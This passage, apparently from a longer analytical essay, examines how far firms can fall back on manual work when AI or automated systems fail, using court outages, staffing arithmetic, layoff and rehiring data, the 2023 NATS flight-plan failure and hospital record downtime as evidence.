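Deferring work is also harder to defend in a long outage. At 600 claims a day, the backlog from a 30-day outage takes only six days to clear, but the first claimant has waited a month. In Kansas, electronic filing for the appeal courts came back in July 2024 after a cyberattack the previous autumn, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Kansas appellate e-filing comes back online following fall cybersecurity incident* (2024). Luckert, the state's chief justice, said the technology staff had to get the district courts running first. Courts cannot put off every appeal for most of a year, so they need another way of working during a failure that long, even if the eventual replacement is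 very fast.

### How automated speed tightens deadlines

A payroll office that has already prepared this month's payments can lose its software for weeks before any employee goes unpaid. A service's *buffer* is how long it can continue on work it did before the failure. In British flight planning, the buffer was about four hours. An insurer that promises a decision within ten days but usually makes one within a day similarly has time to spare.

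Automation makes it tempting to promise faster decisions, which leaves less time to recover from an outage. Suppose the insurer does nothing by hand for five days and then clears its backlog at 600 claims a day, oldest first. If it has promised decisions within ten days, none are late. If it has begun promising them within one day, because the AI made that easy, about 480 of the 500 decisions on backlogged claims are late.

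If automation makes work cheaper and faster, more of it may also arrive. If claims double from 100 to 200 a day while staff can still process only 40 by hand, the share they can handle manually falls from 40 per cent to 20 per cent, even though nobody has lost any skill or left the firm.

The most detailed recent evidence on workload comes from Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley. Ye told interviewer Laura Counts that she had observed a 200-person technology company for eight months and conducted more than 40 interviews. Employees with AI tools worked faster, took on other people's tasks, and sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, often without being asked. Ye thought this extra effort could gradually become what was expected. System administrators in another study had described much the same thing.

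In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, Ranganathan and Ye also describe employees who ran several AI agents in parallel, or revived long-postponed tasks because the AI could handle them in the background. If the AI fails, all of those tasks stop at once, and one person can carry on with only one of them by hand. Some of the revived tasks could presumably wait again, unless a colleague has started to rely on them. The study shows how the pace of work can rise, but it covers a single company and did not examine an outage.

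Evidence about clients is weaker. In Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026), 78 per cent of corporate clients said it was very important or essential that their professional firms use AI to improve quality, and 32 per cent had reconsidered their relationship with firms they thought were falling behind, or planned to do so within a year. The survey covered 1,816 professionals in 62 countries, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026). Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to these professions, and it asked clients about quality rather than speed, although its report also describes in-house departments whose leaders expect AI to make them faster. Only 6 per cent of the clients said that most or all of their firms delivered the improvements, so a firm that had to work by hand for a week might not yet look very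 different from its competitors.

Writers in the accounting press also see clients' expectations rising. Frye (2026), in *Post-AI client expectations*, argues that clients who get instant insights from technology are starting to assume that their accountant should provide them too. Gaetano (2026), in *AI raising expectations for human accountants*, describes clients who now expect better service. Neither article shows that clients have shortened deadlines.

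Lawyers also seem to have less uncommitted time for catching up. According to Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026), the average lawyer recorded 28 per cent of the day as billable in 2016 and 39 per cent in 2025. Clio, which sells software to law firms, projects 42 per cent for 2026, or about 3.4 hours of an eight-hour day. Lawyers also need the remaining hours to run their firms and find clients, so a firm clearing a backlog would have to take time from those hours or from the evenings. The comparison begins well before generative AI, so AI may explain only part of the change.

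Artificial Lawyer's *AI Gains Slim for Most Staff, Is Legal Different?* (2026) describes a survey of 25,000 UK employees by the accounting firm Deloitte, in which most people used AI at work but the majority saw very small gains. Because AI has helped these employees little, losing it may barely slow them down, and the reply that they could still do the work, "only more slowly", holds for them. The difficulty is with the minority whose work has sped up a great deal and whose clients or managers have noticed.

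### When someone can move the deadline

A defender of knowledge work can also point out that many deadlines are conventions. Unlike an engineer dealing with a leaking pipeline, a lawyer can ask a judge for another week, and courts and tax authorities do grant more time in emergencies.

In August 2025 a failure on South Dakota's state network took the courts' online filing, payment and records platforms offline. The chief justice's *Order Declaring Judicial Emergency* (South Dakota Supreme Court, 2025) suspended all deadlines and filing requirements, including statutory ones, and backdated the suspension to 19 August, when the trouble began. DRG News (2025) reported the suspension on 20 August and its end the next day. In the meantime people could still file documents and pay in person at county clerks' offices. The courts thus combined deferral with a manual fallback that lawyers could use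 for urgent filings.

In Idaho, *Extended Time to File Due to Electronic Filing System Outage* (Belodoff, 2025), posted on the state bar's website that September, also announced extra filing time. A court can also make allowances for a shortage of people. When US federal funding lapsed in the autumn of 2025, a bankruptcy court in Georgia kept operating with reduced staff, and its chief judge paused some proceedings and extended some deadlines that involved the federal government (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Georgia, *Court Status and Administrative Order 2025-02*, 2025). Some extensions are very long. *Nebraska Residents Impacted by March Fires Receive IRS Tax Filing Extension* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the US tax authority gave people affected by fires and storms until 1 February 2027 to file and pay.

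Many people feared that computers unable to handle the year 2000 date would fail together. There were many failures, but they stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. He partly credited extensive repairs beforehand and the fact that everyone was watching for trouble. Offices facing an ordinary outage usually have neither advantage.

Extensions do weaken the argument from deadlines, and a firm planning for an outage would be wrong to treat every deadline as immovable. But it would also be unwise to count on an extension, because the people who need one may not learn in time whether they have it. A South Dakota lawyer with a filing due on 19 August had to decide what to do before anyone had granted a backdated extension. When the electronic filing system of the US federal courts had problems on 28 August 2025, several appeals courts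 posted notices for lawyers with documents due that evening, but their guidance varied, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Warn of ‘Disruption’ to Electronic Case Filing System* (2025).

All of these emergencies were also public. Each affected a whole state or court system, and the courts could see the filing outages on their own screens. A law firm whose AI supplier fails is in a weaker position if the court's system is working and the other side has filed on time. It has to persuade a judge that relying on the supplier was reasonable, and the judge may ask why none of its lawyers could write the brief. If the same supplier fails for hundreds of firms at once, a general extension becomes more likely, but firms that want to hire temporary help will be competing for it.

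Extending a deadline protects the person who has to file, but it often makes someone else wait. A parent waits longer for a custody decision when the court suspends its deadlines. Patients waiting for a diagnosis don't benefit when a rule gives the laboratory another week.

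## Cost and headcount: why spare human capacity disappears

An extended deadline gives a firm more time, but how much it can do in that time depends on how many people it still employs. Automation usually saves money by letting fewer people do the same work or the same number do more. Either way, the firm no longer has enough people to do all its work by hand.

### How productivity lowers manual coverage

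Suppose each employee can do *h* cases a week by hand, and automation makes everyone *k* times as productive, so that each does kh. A firm that receives *a* cases a week and employs just enough people to do them has a/(kh) employees. If the automation fails, each of them goes back to *h* cases, and together they do a/k. Manual coverage is that figure divided by *a*, or

1/k.

The number of cases cancels out, so it makes no difference to coverage whether the firm cut its staff or took on more work. Take 50 people who do 500 cases a week by hand, and let *k* be 4:

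| | Before automation | Same work, fewer people | Same people, more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time posts | 50 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Cases a week | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Cases a week the staff could do by hand | 500 | 125 | 500 |
| Manual coverage | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Cases left over in each week of an outage | 0 | 375 | 1,500 |

The firm that cuts staff saves 37.5 posts, and in an outage it would need the same number of extra people to do the other 375 cases. The firm that grows handles 1,500 more cases a week, which is also the number its staff couldn't do by hand in an outage. It has dismissed nobody, so a manager who looked only at staff numbers would see no change.

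The larger firm is better off in one way, though, because it can still do the 500 cases it always did. Its original clients may hardly notice an outage if the newer work can wait, but the firm would need 150 extra people to do everything by hand.

The formula describes a firm with no spare staff. Employing 10 per cent more people than needed raises coverage from 25 to 27.5 per cent, and overtime helps about as much. Redeployment can help more. If the firm moves the 37.5 people to other jobs instead of dismissing them, it can call them back, as long as their new work can wait and they remember how to do the old work. The formula also assumes that people work by hand as fast as they used to, which is the best case.

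If 15 per cent of cases are urgent, as in the earlier insurer example, the staff can still do all the urgent ones by hand until *k* exceeds about 6.7.

### How large k is in practice

If AI speeds up only part of a job, *k* stays small however fast that part becomes. Suppose AI makes half of a job ten times as fast. Work that used to take 40 hours now takes 22, with 20 hours for the unchanged half and two for the other. That makes *k* about 1.8 and coverage about 55 per cent. Even if AI did its half instantly, coverage would be 50 per cent, because it can't fall below the share of the work that AI doesn't speed up. Modest gains therefore leave much of the fallback intact. But if AI makes 90 per cent of the job ten times as fast, the same work takes 7.6 hours and coverage drops to 19 per cent.

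Researchers and companies report widely varying gains. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) mentions a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped customer support workers resolve 15 per cent more problems per hour. With a *k* of 1.15, coverage would be 87 per cent. The workers in that study still dealt with the customers themselves.

Staff can take over even less of the work when the AI deals with customers alone. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled about two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents, according to Huxiu's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), a Chinese article about employers who regretted AI layoffs. If a company kept only enough agents for the remaining third, they could handle only about a third of all chats when the AI failed.

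Salesforce's chief executive told an interviewer that the business software company had cut its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, Customer Experience Dive reported. If the 9,000 had been fully occupied, the remaining 5,000 could handle about 56 per cent of the same volume of enquiries without AI, or a smaller share if the volume grew.

When a person only reviews the AI's output, GDPval's figures give a *k* of about 3.7 and coverage of 27 per cent. A firm that reviews only a sample of the output can have a far higher *k* than any of these, and therefore much lower coverage.

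### Prices and volumes that manual work cannot match

Manual coverage counts the people a firm already has. It doesn't measure whether the firm could afford more of them during an outage, which depends partly on competition.

Suppose each worker in the 50-person example costs $2,000 a week. A case costs $200 in wages when done by hand and $50 when automated with a *k* of 4. Rival firms have the same software, so the price of a case falls to, say, $60. When the automation fails, the 12.5 people on the payroll can complete 125 cases a week by hand at no extra cost. But each temporary worker costs $2,000 a week and completes ten cases, which bring in $600. Hiring temporary workers for the other 375 cases would cost $75,000 and bring in $22,500.

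The firm should hire the temporary workers only if an unfinished case would cost it more than $200, counting the lost fee. Some cases would, because a client might sue or leave. The firm does better to wait on the rest, even if plenty of qualified people are available. In a business with thin margins, such as outsourced accounting, a few weeks of hiring at these rates could use up a year's profit.

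Some automated work also has no manual version to go back to, because nobody could ever have paid people to do it at its present volume. One example is document review in American litigation, where each side has to give the other the relevant documents it holds. Reviewers first decide which documents are relevant and which ones the side may withhold as confidential exchanges with its lawyers.

*Where the Money Goes* (2012), by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of the research institute RAND, examined what eight very large companies spent on producing electronic documents in 57 cases. Review typically took about 73 per cent of that spending. The fastest rate anyone claimed for a person was about 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. Even a trained speed reader gets through only about 600 words in that time and understands about half of them.

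At a more typical rate of 50 documents an hour, reviewing a million documents takes 20,000 hours. A firm with six weeks to finish would need about 83 people working full time. *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms* (2019) notes that court schedules usually take little account of the number of documents, and calls it "essentially impracticable" to review every document that might be in scope.

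The difference in cost is larger still. *Learning from Litigation* (2024) puts human review at $0.50 to $1.00 a document and tools based on large language models at about $0.002. Reviewing a million documents would therefore cost $500,000 to $1 million by hand and about $2,000 with the software, although people still have to read the documents the software selects. Competition has since lowered the price of automated review. Benjamin Chi of the law firm Finnegan describes a price war that began in October 2025, when the supplier Relativity included unlimited AI-assisted review in one of its products and a rival soon announced something similar.

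ComplexDiscovery's *A Complete Analysis of the Winter 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey*, based on 53 responses, found that many practitioners had not yet used AI-assisted review. They can still fall back on manual review because they never stopped doing it. But a firm that has quoted clients fixed fees based on the automated cost couldn't survive many cases in which it had to replace the software with 83 people.

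Lawyers can instead review fewer documents. They have long narrowed the pile by date and keyword, and the two sides can agree on a smaller set or ask the judge to order one. This reduced service will leave some relevant documents unread, but it may still be good enough, because full human review was never very consistent. RAND describes an experiment in which seven teams of lawyers with similar training judged the same 28,000 documents, grouped into 12,000 families. One team thought 23 per cent of the families were relevant to the request, and another thought 54 per cent were.

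### Whether reserve staff pay for themselves

A firm could keep *reserve staff*, people able and available to do the work by hand although normal operation does not need them. This resembles insurance. If the reserve costs *R* a year, the chance of a failure in any year is *p*, and the reserve would prevent a loss of *L* when one happens, it pays for itself on average if

pL > R.

*L* is only the part of the loss that the reserve would prevent, which excludes any damage done while an error is still silent.

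At $100,000 a year for each post, the firm that cut its staff to 12.5 would pay $3.75 million a year to keep the other 37.5 people in reserve. If it expects a serious failure once in ten years, the reserve is worth its cost only if it would prevent more than $37.5 million of damage per failure. The firm earns only $1.5 million a year in revenue, from 25,000 cases at $60 each, so no firm in this position would keep a full reserve.

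A reserve for urgent cases alone costs much less. With 75 urgent cases a week, the remaining 12.5 people can do them all by hand, so the firm needs no reserve. Suppose the software improves until *k* is 20. The firm now needs only 2.5 people for its 500 cases, and they could do 25 by hand. To cover all the urgent cases, it would have to keep five more people, at a total cost of $500,000 a year. That is worth the money if failures come once every ten years and each would otherwise do more than $5 million of damage.

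That reserve adds $20 to the cost of each case, which now needs only $10 of labour. As the automation improves, the same reserve takes up a growing share of the firm's spending, so it looks increasingly extravagant. A rival without one can charge much less. Clients may prefer the firm that could keep working through an outage, but they can't easily tell which firm that is until one happens.

The firm can reduce *R* by giving the five people other useful work that they can drop in an emergency. If that work is worth four-fifths of their pay, the reserve costs $100,000 a year, and the damage it has to prevent falls to $1 million per failure. But colleagues come to depend on the other work, and a manager who is short of staff will want to make the arrangement permanent.

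When failures are rare, firms are discouraged from paying for a reserve even if it costs less than the expected loss. Suppose a failure has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year and would do $20 million of preventable damage. The expected loss is $1 million a year, twice the $500,000 a year that the reserve costs. But there is a 77 per cent chance (0.95 to the fifth power) of going five years without a failure. A manager who abolishes the reserve will most likely save $2.5 million over that time and have changed jobs before anything goes wrong. Nobody can know the chance of failure very precisely, so a manager who wants to save the money can usually find an estimate low enough to justify abolishing the reserve.

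Part of the damage also falls on people outside the firm. If an insurer takes a month to decide a claim, the claimant may spend that month in a damaged house, and the insurer will count this in *L* only if the claimant can sue, complain to a regulator or take their business elsewhere. A small firm can't lose more than it owns, so a failure that does $20 million of damage may cost its owners much less. A firm can therefore serve its own interests by rejecting a reserve that would be worth having if everyone's losses were counted.

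### What has happened to headcount

Coverage can fall without anyone losing a job, so employment figures are an imperfect guide to it. The research firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 and found that only 20 per cent had reduced their number of agents because of AI. Another 55 per cent had kept staffing stable while serving more customers. If AI made the extra volume possible, coverage has fallen in both groups, and the group with stable staffing is much larger. More cuts may follow, since over 80 per cent of the organisations expected to reduce their number of agents, according to Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths* (2025).

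The best evidence on whole economies comes from payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at the firms in the sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

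Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these findings as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they control for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI.

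*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of AI. It tracks 5,414 firms that employ 38 per cent of American programmers. All of them already used GitHub, a code-storage service, when it launched its AI assistant, Copilot, for large firms in January 2023. Firms could more easily buy Copilot at their regular contract reviews, which they had scheduled before Copilot existed. Raymond and Dillon could therefore compare firms with early reviews to similar firms with later ones.

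Among firms that adopted Copilot because of their review date, hiring of technical staff fell by 29 per cent after a year, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 per cent, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. Departures did not change either. The total number of technical staff also held steady, because the missing recruits were less than 0.2 per cent of the average firm's workforce each quarter. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The data end in mid-2025, so the study offers little evidence about the much stronger agents that came later.

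These two studies are fairly good news for falling back on manual work today, because the experienced people who know how to do it are mostly still employed. The outlook for later years is worse because firms are recruiting fewer of the people who would eventually replace them.

Broader figures also suggest that firms are shrinking by not hiring. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to research summarised in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

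Call centres can shrink in this way especially fast. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, puts staff turnover in American centres at 30 to 45 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, a centre that stopped replacing leavers would lose half its staff in two years without layoffs. Worldwide, headcount has fallen only slightly so far. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) found it 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, after eight consecutive quarters of year-on-year decline. The fall started in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread, though the timing doesn't prove that chatbots caused it.

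In the Philippines, by contrast, contact centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025 to reach 1.68 million, according to industry figures reported by The Straits Times. AI may have helped these firms win more work, or they may be taking over jobs from richer countries. Either way, the growth doesn't show that their manual coverage hasn't fallen. If a centre's staff grew by 4 per cent while AI made each person 15 per cent more productive, the centre could take on about 20 per cent more work, but doing so would reduce its manual coverage to 87 per cent.

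Layoffs that employers openly attribute to AI are increasing from a low level. Employers cited AI in 121,401 announced American job cuts from January to October 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025 (Hong, 2026, *'AI rebounding'*). That was about a fifth of all cuts announced in those ten months. In November the share was 28 per cent (Inland News Today, 2026, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*), but by then total announced cuts were down 41 per cent from a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

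Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts that November, their highest monthly total on record. These are only plans, and employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. But if the insurers make the cuts and AI does take over the work, some real insurers will resemble the hypothetical one with 40 per cent coverage.

### Hiring people back

A firm that has let its staff go may be able to hire them again if the automation disappoints. Several companies have rehired staff or withdrawn planned job cuts. Klarna began recruiting human agents again after its chief executive said it had gone too far, although a spokesperson told Hong that it was hiring only a "small number". Huxiu reports that Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 planned job cuts when calls to its staff rose after it introduced an AI service. Syndio, an American company that makes software for pay decisions, laid off a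 labour economist who had worked there for five years in May 2026. It rehired him in August, after the resignations of other employees it had wanted to keep.

Surveys suggest that such reversals are common, though they do not show exactly how common. Hong describes a July 2026 survey by the recruitment company Robert Half, in which 32 per cent of American hiring managers whose organisations had eliminated positions because of AI said they later had to reinstate the same or similar ones. Careerminds, which helps laid-off workers find new jobs, surveyed 600 human resources staff who had taken part in layoffs. Huxiu reports that more than half of the firms in that survey that had cut jobs because of AI were hiring again within six months. Robert Half and Careerminds both earn money when people change jobs, so they have some interest in these results.

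A third survey's result is hard to believe. SHL, which sells employee assessments, reported that 19.1 per cent of American respondents had lost a job to AI and then been invited back. That would be about 30 million people, but employers cited AI in only about 176,000 announced job cuts from January 2025 through October 2026. Announcements miss many layoffs, but too few to explain the gap. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) points out that the survey relied on self-reports and counted invitations, not completed rehires.

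SHL's findings on what people would want before returning are more plausible. Only 8 per cent would refuse under any circumstances, while 51 per cent would want a substantial pay rise. Former employees therefore seem willing to return for higher pay. Gartner (2026) likewise predicts that by 2029 employers will need to rehire 30 per cent of the people they laid off because of AI, often at a significantly higher cost. Gartner sells advice on the subject, but one would expect an employer to pay more when it needs particular people quickly.

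These companies' AI was still working, only less well than they had hoped, and they could take months to recruit. Ford, whose automated quality checks had fallen short, took three years to hire, promote or bring back about 350 experienced engineers, according to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026). Rehiring is a reasonable response to losing a system permanently, but it is almost no help in a five-day failure, which will be over before the first contract is signed.

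Even when the loss is permanent, a backlog builds up while the firm hires. Suppose the firm with 12.5 employees loses its software for good and fills the other 37.5 posts at a steady rate over 26 weeks. It falls behind by 375 cases in the first week and by fewer each week after that. By the end, it has a backlog of about 4,900 cases, or nearly ten weeks' work, which it can't clear without employing more than 50 people.

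Companies can bring in temporary workers sooner if many people already do the same kind of work. When RAND studied document review, companies hired lawyers by the project or used agencies that kept lists of them. Some sent work to lawyers in India and the Philippines, despite worries about security and supervision. A lawyer who had reviewed documents for one company could do it for another with little training. Temporary insurance claims workers would need longer, because they would have to learn the particular insurer's rules.

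But a market like this needs regular customers. If software takes over most document review, the project lawyers will find other work and the agencies' lists will shrink. Former call centre workers may be easier to find. Revelio Labs reports that in middle-income countries half of those who change jobs move to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Many of them might return temporarily for a higher wage, if their new employers would release them.

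Hiring is hardest when many firms lose the same AI supplier at once. Suppose an agency has 300 suitable people available. A single firm like the one in the example could hire the 37.5 people it needs and do all its work by hand. If 100 such firms call on the same morning, they need 3,750 people together. If the agency divides its people equally, each firm gets three, which raises its coverage from 25 per cent to 31 per cent.

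A shared failure makes manual work easier to pay for. When only one firm's automation fails, its rivals still charge $60 a case, so the firm loses money on every case it gives to a temporary worker. When all the firms lose the same supplier, clients can't go elsewhere, and those with urgent cases may agree to pay $200 or more. But higher prices can't increase the number of trained people by the end of the week, so they mainly determine which clients get the few who are available.

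A firm might instead pay an agency in advance to keep people on standby. This is cheaper than employing them because the agency can promise the same people to many clients, which works as long as the clients' failures come at different times. If the clients use the same AI supplier, one failure could leave them all needing those people at once. If the standby staff also rely on the failed AI system, the firm loses both its system and its backup to the same cause, which is called a *common-mode failure*. Before relying on a standby contract, a firm therefore needs to know which AI supplier the agency's other clients use and whether the standby staff can work without AI.

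## Two services that went back to manual work: flight plans and hospital records

In August 2023 a computer system and its backup failed for the same reason at the company that runs Britain's air traffic control, and staff had to type in flight plans by hand. The inquiry that followed also published an estimate of what a large reserve of staff would have cost, which organisations rarely disclose.

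NATS, the company that guides aircraft flying over the UK, lost the system that prepares flight plans for its controllers' screens. The controllers kept their radar and radios throughout. Most of this account comes from the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel of four outside experts wrote for the regulator.

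### How one flight plan stopped two computers

Before a flight, the airline files a plan that gives the type of aircraft, its speed and its route, described partly as a list of named points called waypoints. Eurocontrol, which manages the European air traffic network, converts the plan to a standard format, adds more waypoints and sends it to the countries that need it. The NATS system then works out which part of the route lies in UK airspace and passes that part to the controllers.

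At 08:32 on Monday 28 August, a public holiday, a flight plan arrived for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and searched for the point where it would leave. It discarded two candidates that Eurocontrol had added because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore placed the UK exit point far earlier on the route than the entry point. It then disconnected itself, as designed, to prevent corrupt data from reaching a controller.

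The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. All this took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, which would have protected it from many physical faults. But it ran the same software, so the same plan produced the same error, which is called a common-mode failure. NATS told the panel that the main obstacle to using different software was the cost of developing it and proving it safe. NATS uses different software only in the backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio.

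The airline's plan met the international standard, and the system had processed more than 15 million others without this problem. The shutdown was close to what Bainbridge wanted when she asked for automatic systems to fail obviously, since engineers received an alert at once and no controller saw a false route. But when the system failed on that one plan, it stopped processing all the others too.

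An earlier version of the software would have avoided this. In an addendum to the review, the Civil Aviation Authority's panel reports that the original 2018 program contained a check that would have sent this plan to a person and continued processing the rest. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, left the check out when it rewrote the program in 2021. NATS had not known about the check. With it in place, staff would have had to handle only one plan manually, the kind of job they did every day.

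### Sixty plans an hour

NATS already had staff who could enter flight plans by hand. They normally corrected the few plans that the software rejected, and NATS had enough terminals and staff for that work. Its control centre at Swanwick, in southern England, had seven terminals. The centre at Prestwick, in Scotland, also had some, but the staff there had learned only how to make minor edits.

Staff at Swanwick could enter about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, or one every seven minutes at each terminal. The software typically processed 700 to 800 in a busy hour, so manual entry could cover only 7.5 per cent of an 800-plan hour. NATS's investigation describes the process in the late 1990s as mainly manual, with software taking over most of it in 2004.

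The controllers' system always held flight plans for the next four hours, but staff could rely on them for only about two. Aircraft change speed, height and route, and without the software the stored plans went steadily out of date. Staff had to spend most of their effort updating plans for aircraft already in the air, which left little time for flights that had not yet left. NATS told the panel that after about two hours there would be more changes than people could enter, so it would have to restrict traffic however many hours of plans it had stored. Some of its own staff had expected restrictions only towards the end of the four hours.

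From 11:00, NATS limited UK traffic to 360 flights an hour, about three-quarters of the expected demand. It cut the limit to 60 from 12:30 and to 30 from 13:00. Work at the terminals was growing because neighbouring countries kept sending notice of aircraft that would reach UK airspace within 30 to 40 minutes, and staff had to enter those first. Disruption also tends to produce more changes, because airlines look for other routes and departure times to avoid it. A coverage figure based on normal demand therefore overstates how well people will cope when the failure creates extra work.

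NATS dealt with most of the shortfall by delaying aircraft on the ground in Europe, which could wait for a departure slot, unlike those already in the air or coming from further away. Staff also picked out 365 flights that could safely go ahead despite the limits. About 75 per cent of the day's planned flights operated, and NATS found no safety incidents caused by the failure. Manual processing could therefore handle the flights that couldn't wait, but it had far too little capacity for the rest.

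The software began processing plans again at 14:27, and NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03, but passengers waited much longer. The failure affected more than 700,000 people, about 300,000 of them through cancelled flights, and Bristol Airport was still dealing with the consequences a week later. By the evening of the failure, the airspace had plenty of room. Gatwick expected four arrivals an hour at 20:30, instead of the usual 20 or so, because airlines had already cancelled flights and had aircraft and crews in the wrong places. Replacement flights filled up quickly at the busiest time of year. As the backlog formula predicts, a service with little spare capacity takes a long time to catch up, even after a short interruption.

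### The price of a larger reserve

The panel pressed NATS on whether it could expand manual entry. NATS replied that matching 80 per cent of the software's capacity would take about 200 more staff, on a round-the-clock roster for the busiest seven months, and would cost £10.75 million a year. The pace of the existing terminals helps explain the staffing figure. At that pace, entering 640 plans an hour would keep about 75 people typing at once, and they would need others to relieve them.

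NATS also expected that so much manual entry would cause more errors, and considered the resulting safety risk unacceptable. The panel accepted that neither safety nor cost justified a reserve on this scale, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements that would keep more flights moving.

According to the panel, the incident probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total. Under the insurance calculation used earlier for reserve staff, a reserve that prevented all of that loss would break even if such a failure happened once every seven to nine years. The system had been in service for just under five years when it failed. On these figures alone, the reserve looks like a reasonable purchase.

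But the reserve of extra staff could not have prevented the whole loss. Even with them, NATS could have entered only four-fifths of the usual number of plans, and it would have had additional changes to enter. NATS says that a small cut in capacity can cause disproportionately large delays. If the reserve had prevented half the loss, it would have paid for itself only if a failure occurred about every four years.

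The comparison also leaves out the errors. An air traffic controller may not notice a mistyped route, and a single collision would outweigh any saving from fewer cancelled flights. Nobody knows how often to expect a failure like this, because one in five years is too few to estimate a rate from, and NATS has since corrected the fault that caused it. The 200 people would have protected only this system, one of about 270 that NATS operates.

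Counting other omitted factors would strengthen the case for the reserve. The panel could not measure passengers' losses accurately, and its total leaves out harms such as a missed wedding or a night on an airport floor. The estimate of the reserve's cost came from NATS, which was arguing against the idea. Airlines bore about £65 million of the damage, so NATS would have been paying for a reserve that mainly saved other companies money.

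The panel's verdict still seems right, partly because NATS could have reduced the damage more cheaply by repairing the software sooner. The engineers on duty first tried restarting it. They then called a specialist at home, who could not fix it remotely and did not reach Swanwick until 11:47. NATS contacted the manufacturer at 12:39, more than four hours after the shutdown. By 12:58 the manufacturer had told staff how to isolate the faulty plan, which a queue had been sending back to the software at every restart. Staff had believed that no data was getting through, so they had ruled out a single bad plan and were looking for a more complicated fault.

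If NATS had called the manufacturer three hours earlier and everything else had taken the same time, the software would have been working again at about 11:30, before the two most severe restrictions. This estimate may be optimistic, because the manufacturer said the engineers' earlier work had helped it rule out other causes. Some smaller delays were also avoidable. At one point an engineer typed the correct password into a server that could not verify it, because the password database was on the other server.

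Having better engineers on site at all times would also have been expensive. NATS put the cost at £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year for 102 more people, and the panel thought there was a case for this only in the summer and at other busy times. But the engineers might have shortened many kinds of failure, most of which people trained to type flight plans could do little about.

Entering flight plans is much narrower than most professional work. The airline has already decided where the aircraft will go, and the person at the terminal puts that decision into a form the system can read. Someone assessing an insurance claim or preparing a tax return also has to make the decision. Keeping people in reserve for that work would probably cost more per head and require more practice. But most claims and tax returns can wait longer than an aircraft over the Atlantic, so an insurer might need far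 less than 80 per cent coverage. As in the NATS case, a fallback for this work could have a prompt alarm, working equipment and competent staff, and still be much too small.

### Paper procedures in hospitals

Hospitals are better placed than NATS was to fall back on manual work. Electronic records hold a patient's history and carry orders and test results between departments, but people still examine patients, give drugs and perform operations. Losing the records therefore slows clinicians' work but does not stop all of it. Most hospitals also have procedures for "downtime", when the record system is unavailable, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How EHR downtime affects clinical outcomes*.

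Past experience of manual work can make managers confident. *Are You Ready for EHR Downtime Questions to Ask* describes a hypothetical hospital with 70 operations scheduled on the morning its record system falters. The administrators are unconcerned because "we kept records on paper for years". People who believe knowledge work can fall back on manual work make the same argument.

Planned downtime offers some support for this view, though only under easy conditions. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that switched off its system from 2:00 to 3:30 in the morning after warning every department. The hospital had 1,936 inpatients, but staff issued only 22 prescriptions during the shutdown, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to carry out. Staff wrote them in an emergency program, so the fallback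 was also software. Choosing the quietest hours was sensible for patients, but the shutdown doesn't show how staff would cope on a busy morning.

A breakdown in Sweden is closer to a real test. In November 2017 a county with three emergency hospitals updated its record system, expecting 44 hours of downtime. The new version needed more server capacity than the county had, and the downtime lasted 96 hours. Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms were already studying workload in the three emergency departments, so they could compare the breakdown with the days around it (*Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, 2019).

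| Hospital | How staff kept track of patients | Extra staff | Median stay, normal | Median stay, downtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping | Separate digital list | A doctor, a nurse and an assistant nurse | 3 h 56 min | 4 h 15 min |
| Norrköping | No replacement system | One junior doctor in the daytime | 3 h 34 min | 4 h 50 min |
| Motala | Whiteboard | One doctor to assess arrivals in the daytime | 2 h 47 min | 2 h 51 min |

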